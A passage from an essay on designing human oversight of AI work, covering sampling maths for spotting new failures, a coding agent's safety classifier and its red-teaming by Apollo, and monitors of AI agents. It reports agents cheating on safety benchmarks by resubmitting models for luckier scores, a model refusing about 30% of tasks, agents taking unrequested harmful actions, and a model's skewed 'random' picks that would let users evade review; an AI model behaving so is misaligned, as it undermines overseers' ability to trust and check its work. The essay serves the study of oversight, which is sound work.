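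*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, has a longer list for a similar purpose. It describes eleven characteristics of a task that matter when someone hands it to an AI agent, including how easily others can verify the result and whether they can reverse its effects. It also discusses how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes. That number matters for the last of the five questions, because someone who could spot a failure in one agent's work may miss it when watching thirty.

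### The arrangements and their costs

One option is to do the work by hand before automating it, as Toyota does with crankshafts. For AI systems, this means reading the records of what they did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends exploring the raw records by hand, partly because what readers notice can shape the programs that later scan the rest. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), each researcher read 100 conversations to help the team agree on eight kinds of hidden failure, and the study then applied those categories to 10,000 conversations. Reading by hand delays automation and is likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100.

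An organisation can also keep some of the work manual permanently. This preserves skills and can reveal things that automation misses. Unaided penetration testers, for example, made 16 findings that the AI-assisted group did not. But keeping work manual costs money every year, and the benefit is hard to see when nothing goes wrong. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep handing over more work. It recommends that teams keep a register of every task they have delegated, with the reason and the results so far, and that they be able to take a task back without stigma.

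Giving someone the power to stop the process works only if stopping is easy and somebody then looks for the cause of the stop. At NUMMI, stops took up about 30 minutes of each eight-hour shift, or 6%. A program can hold this power too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that used to ask its user to approve individual actions. In auto mode, a second program, a classifier, checks the actions and blocks dangerous ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

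Moving people from approving to investigating changes their work more than it changes the number of people needed. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) draws on interviews at industrial firms about AI that predicts when equipment needs repair. Some interviewees imagined a supervisor who would approve each repair prompted by an alarm across a series of workstations. The plant operators doubted that such a person would know the machines well enough. In the alternative, operators watch both the plant and the sensor data, inspect the machine when they see signs of a problem in either, and help decide whether the AI needs changing.

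At a pump manufacturer, technicians and data analysts work out together why the AI flagged a pump, then add a rule to an older, simpler monitoring program. This process covers all four steps of improvement, with the AI doing the noticing. But it takes time, and managers at another company feared that staff would adjust the alarms to reduce their own maintenance work. Herrmann compares ways of organising the work but doesn't measure which led to faster improvement.

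The remaining arrangement is to have people read random samples of what the machine does. Its value is the easiest to calculate.

### A safety-testing pipeline

Imagine a company that tests each new AI model by putting it through thousands of simulated conversations and tasks. The surroundings change with every model, so the table covers only the other four questions:

| Step | Undisputed score? | Failures show themselves? | Cost of a miss | Could a person notice? | Arrangement |
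|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | No | No | High | Sometimes | People choose, AI suggests |
| Running the tests | Yes | Mostly | Low | No sooner than a program | No people |
| Scoring known failures | Mostly | No | High | Yes, by rescoring | Program scores, people recheck a sample |
| Finding new kinds of failure | No | No | High | Sometimes | People read runs |
| Checking a repair | Yes, for known failures | Partly | High | Rarely | Program, using tests that the repairers never saw |

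*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a tool that divides the choice of tests in a similar way. A person specifies the type of user, the product and the failures to look for. An AI model then proposes tests, which the person can use, change or ignore.

The search for new kinds of failure is where the number of readers and their choice of material matter most. Suppose a new failure appears in 0.1% of runs. One person reads 50 runs a day, chosen at random, and recognises the failure in half of the runs that contain it. The expected number of recognised cases per day is

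50 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.025,

so the person first notices the failure after 40 days on average. They could easily take longer. There is a 37% chance that they still haven't noticed it after 40 days, and a 5% chance after 120.

A filter can shorten the wait. This is a program that picks out the runs most likely to contain something wrong, such as those with the worst scores. If 2% of the runs it selects contain the new failure, the average wait falls to 2 days. But if the filter is blind to this kind of failure and never selects it, the person will never see it, however carefully they read. Splitting the 50 runs protects against this:

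| Runs read each day | Average wait if the filter works | Average wait if the filter is blind |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 40 days | 40 days |
| 50 filtered | 2 days | Never |
| 40 filtered, 10 random | 2.5 days | 200 days |
| 25 filtered, 25 random | 3.8 days | 80 days |

Some of the runs people read therefore have to be chosen at random, possibly more than seems natural. If there is a one-in-five chance that the filter can't detect the next new failure, the average wait is shortest, at about 16 days, when 36 of the 50 runs are chosen at random. If the chance is one in twenty, about half should be random. A company that cares mostly about the typical case could choose fewer at random, because rare long waits weigh heavily in these averages.

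The recognition rate of one half is the weakest part of the calculation. It treats each sighting as an independent chance to recognise the problem, but a reader who doesn't realise that a certain behaviour is harmful may miss it every time. Two readers with different backgrounds could then catch much more than one reader with twice the hours. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* also notes that reviewing a single conversation thoroughly can take extensive research, and that people often need AI assistance to do it.

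An AI model could do the reading instead. If the company produces 10,000 runs a day, about ten contain the failure. A model that read them all and detected only one in twenty of the failures would find the first in two days on average, as fast as the person with the good filter. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites several successes. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts automatically and found, among other problems, that a model had refused about 30% of its tasks. The pass rate alone would have made this look like a lack of ability. Automated reading is a strong alternative to human reading, but a model that never detects a certain kind of failure leaves the same gap as a blind filter.

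The company should draw the random sample with ordinary code rather than ask an AI agent to choose it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. In one test, GPT-6 Sol picked a reasonable-looking number of requests, 17 of 1,008, but all 17 were among the 18 whose identification numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew this and could choose their own number could have avoided review. In an earlier test, the other three models picked between none and four of 1,008 requests. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly.

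Reading runs at random also lets the company estimate the chance that the next run will contain a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing method estimates this by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of runs read. If a reader has gone through 2,000 random runs and seen six kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

The simple estimate is not a guarantee, especially if a company keeps checking it and stops when it likes the answer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester checks it. The paper also shows how a cheap AI labeller could do part of the reading. The limit then remains valid only if every real failure, including those the labeller would pass as fine, has some chance of being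 reliably checked.

One test measured how many reliable checks were needed to establish, from records of coding agents, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Checking every session took 3,045 checks. Using the AI labeller with random checks took 896, but required going through 8,943 sessions. An AI model also supplied the "reliable" labels, so the test shows that the statistics work, but not how well people would recognise the failures.

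Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling deals with a very rare catastrophe. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, the reader in the example would take about 110 years to notice it. The company would have to provoke such failures through red-teaming, or limit what the model can do.

### A red-teaming programme

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its classifier for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier one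 had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier one had caught.

Scoring is easy here because Apollo knew where it had put each attack, so a program can rerun the attacks and count the misses. Conditions change whenever the agent gets a new model or tool. A miss can do serious harm, since an attack might leak a company's source code, and outside a test it may go unnoticed. People are therefore most useful for thinking of attacks unlike the existing ones and working out why the classifier missed some. The results on the unseen attacks are good evidence that the repair wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had received, but they can't reveal a kind of attack that Apollo didn't think of.

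Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those that went through manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Neither figure would include any kind of harm that the safety system can't detect. The obvious addition would be to read a random sample of unflagged sessions from users who have agreed to share them.

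### A line of safety research

Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten known alignment failures, a project that needs people in different places. The benchmarks give a clear score and the agents search faster than any person could, so a person who approved each experiment would mostly slow them down. Reviewing all 1,601 methods the agents proposed, at an hour each, would take one person about 40 working weeks.

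But the score doesn't show whether an agent cheated. An AI monitor read the agents' records and caught cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Nobody knows how many cheats the monitor missed. If 1% of the remaining 1,562 methods involved cheating, a random sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one, and a reader might still fail to recognise it. Chen and colleagues made the methods easier to review by having each agent write a short paper about its method before it saw any results, so it could not change its explanation afterwards.

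People are hardest to replace in choosing benchmarks and looking for failures that no benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues suggest building a program that could turn a few examples of a new failure into a reliable test. Spotting one strange conversation would then be more valuable, because the agents could start working on the problem within hours or days.

Bowkis and colleagues expect people's jobs to change as automation advances. At first, people set the targets and judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. Later, agents invent the metrics and assemble more of the evidence, while people act more like a body that funds research and evaluates the results. People would then review work they understand less well, so their approval would be worth less. One proposed remedy is for agents to condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time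 to check.

### A protocol for not automating

A team at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander has proposed a more formal way to decide. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, score a role from 0 to 1 on four kinds of risk and check the scores in order. The first failed check determines the outcome:

| Check | Required result | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of automating | At least 15% | Keep the person |
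| Loss of knowledge that nobody has written down | Below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| Loss of resilience | Below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| Exposure to regulation | Below 0.70 | AI acts, a person supervises |
| Loss of trust and morale | Below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI acts, a person supervises |

The team applied this to four invented roles, each of which would be 50% cheaper to automate. Invoice entry passed every check. Reviewing software architecture scored 0.80 for loss of knowledge, and handling production breakdowns scored 0.82 for loss of resilience, so people kept both jobs. Coaching managers scored 0.83 on trust and morale, so AI would only assist.

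The protocol covers things the five questions leave out, such as regulation and customers' trust. It also requires an organisation to record its reasons and review them regularly. It includes a warning for when automated tasks account for at least 80% of the working time in a process, because individually safe decisions can together leave nobody able to run the whole process.

The protocol's treatment of unexpected problems seems backwards. One input to the resilience score is whether the role detects novel threats, and answering yes lowers the calculated risk of automating it, so an organisation following the formula would be more willing to automate a role whose holder notices new problems. For a role with no manual backup, an hour of tolerable downtime, five dependent automated systems and 5% of cases passed to a person, the formula gives 0.82 if the role doesn't detect novel threats,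 and the organisation keeps the person. If the role does detect them, the score is 0.65 and the role passes. The input would make sense if it described the automated replacement, but the protocol defines it as what the role does today.

The protocol also includes no check on whether a supervisor could notice a failure. Two of its outcomes have a person supervise an AI, and the 80% warning disappears if regulators require a person somewhere in the process, even though a legal requirement doesn't make that person able to see what is going wrong. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and thresholds came from discussion within the laboratory, and they have no results yet from comparing the protocol with the outcomes of past decisions, so for now it is more useful as a list of things to discuss than as a calculation.

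### Where people add delay and no detection

The best evidence for removing people from a step comes from the approval prompts that auto mode replaced. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

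Whether to keep the person depends more on how many of the classifier's misses they catch than on either detection rate. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have interrupted someone at every prompt. At ten seconds each, 1,000 prompts take nearly three hours.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits from the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where deleting a database would have done them no harm. But developers working on their own projects don't seem to be much more careful, since they approve 97% of prompts. Many have stopped looking at the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users give the agent more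 autonomy as they gain experience. So for many users, the realistic alternative to the classifier is no check.

Before removing a person, other organisations could run the same test by planting failures, counting how many the person catches that the program misses, and comparing that number with the delay the person adds. The result would apply only to the kinds of failure they plant. The commands Anthropic planted were obviously dangerous, the kind its classifier is meant to block, so the trial justifies no longer having people answer the prompts, but not ending the search for new problems.

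The same person may also be more useful reviewing plans than individual prompts. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or a misunderstood request, not danger. To test whether people notice danger in a plan, Anthropic could hide a dangerous step in one, as it did with the commands, and count how many people object.
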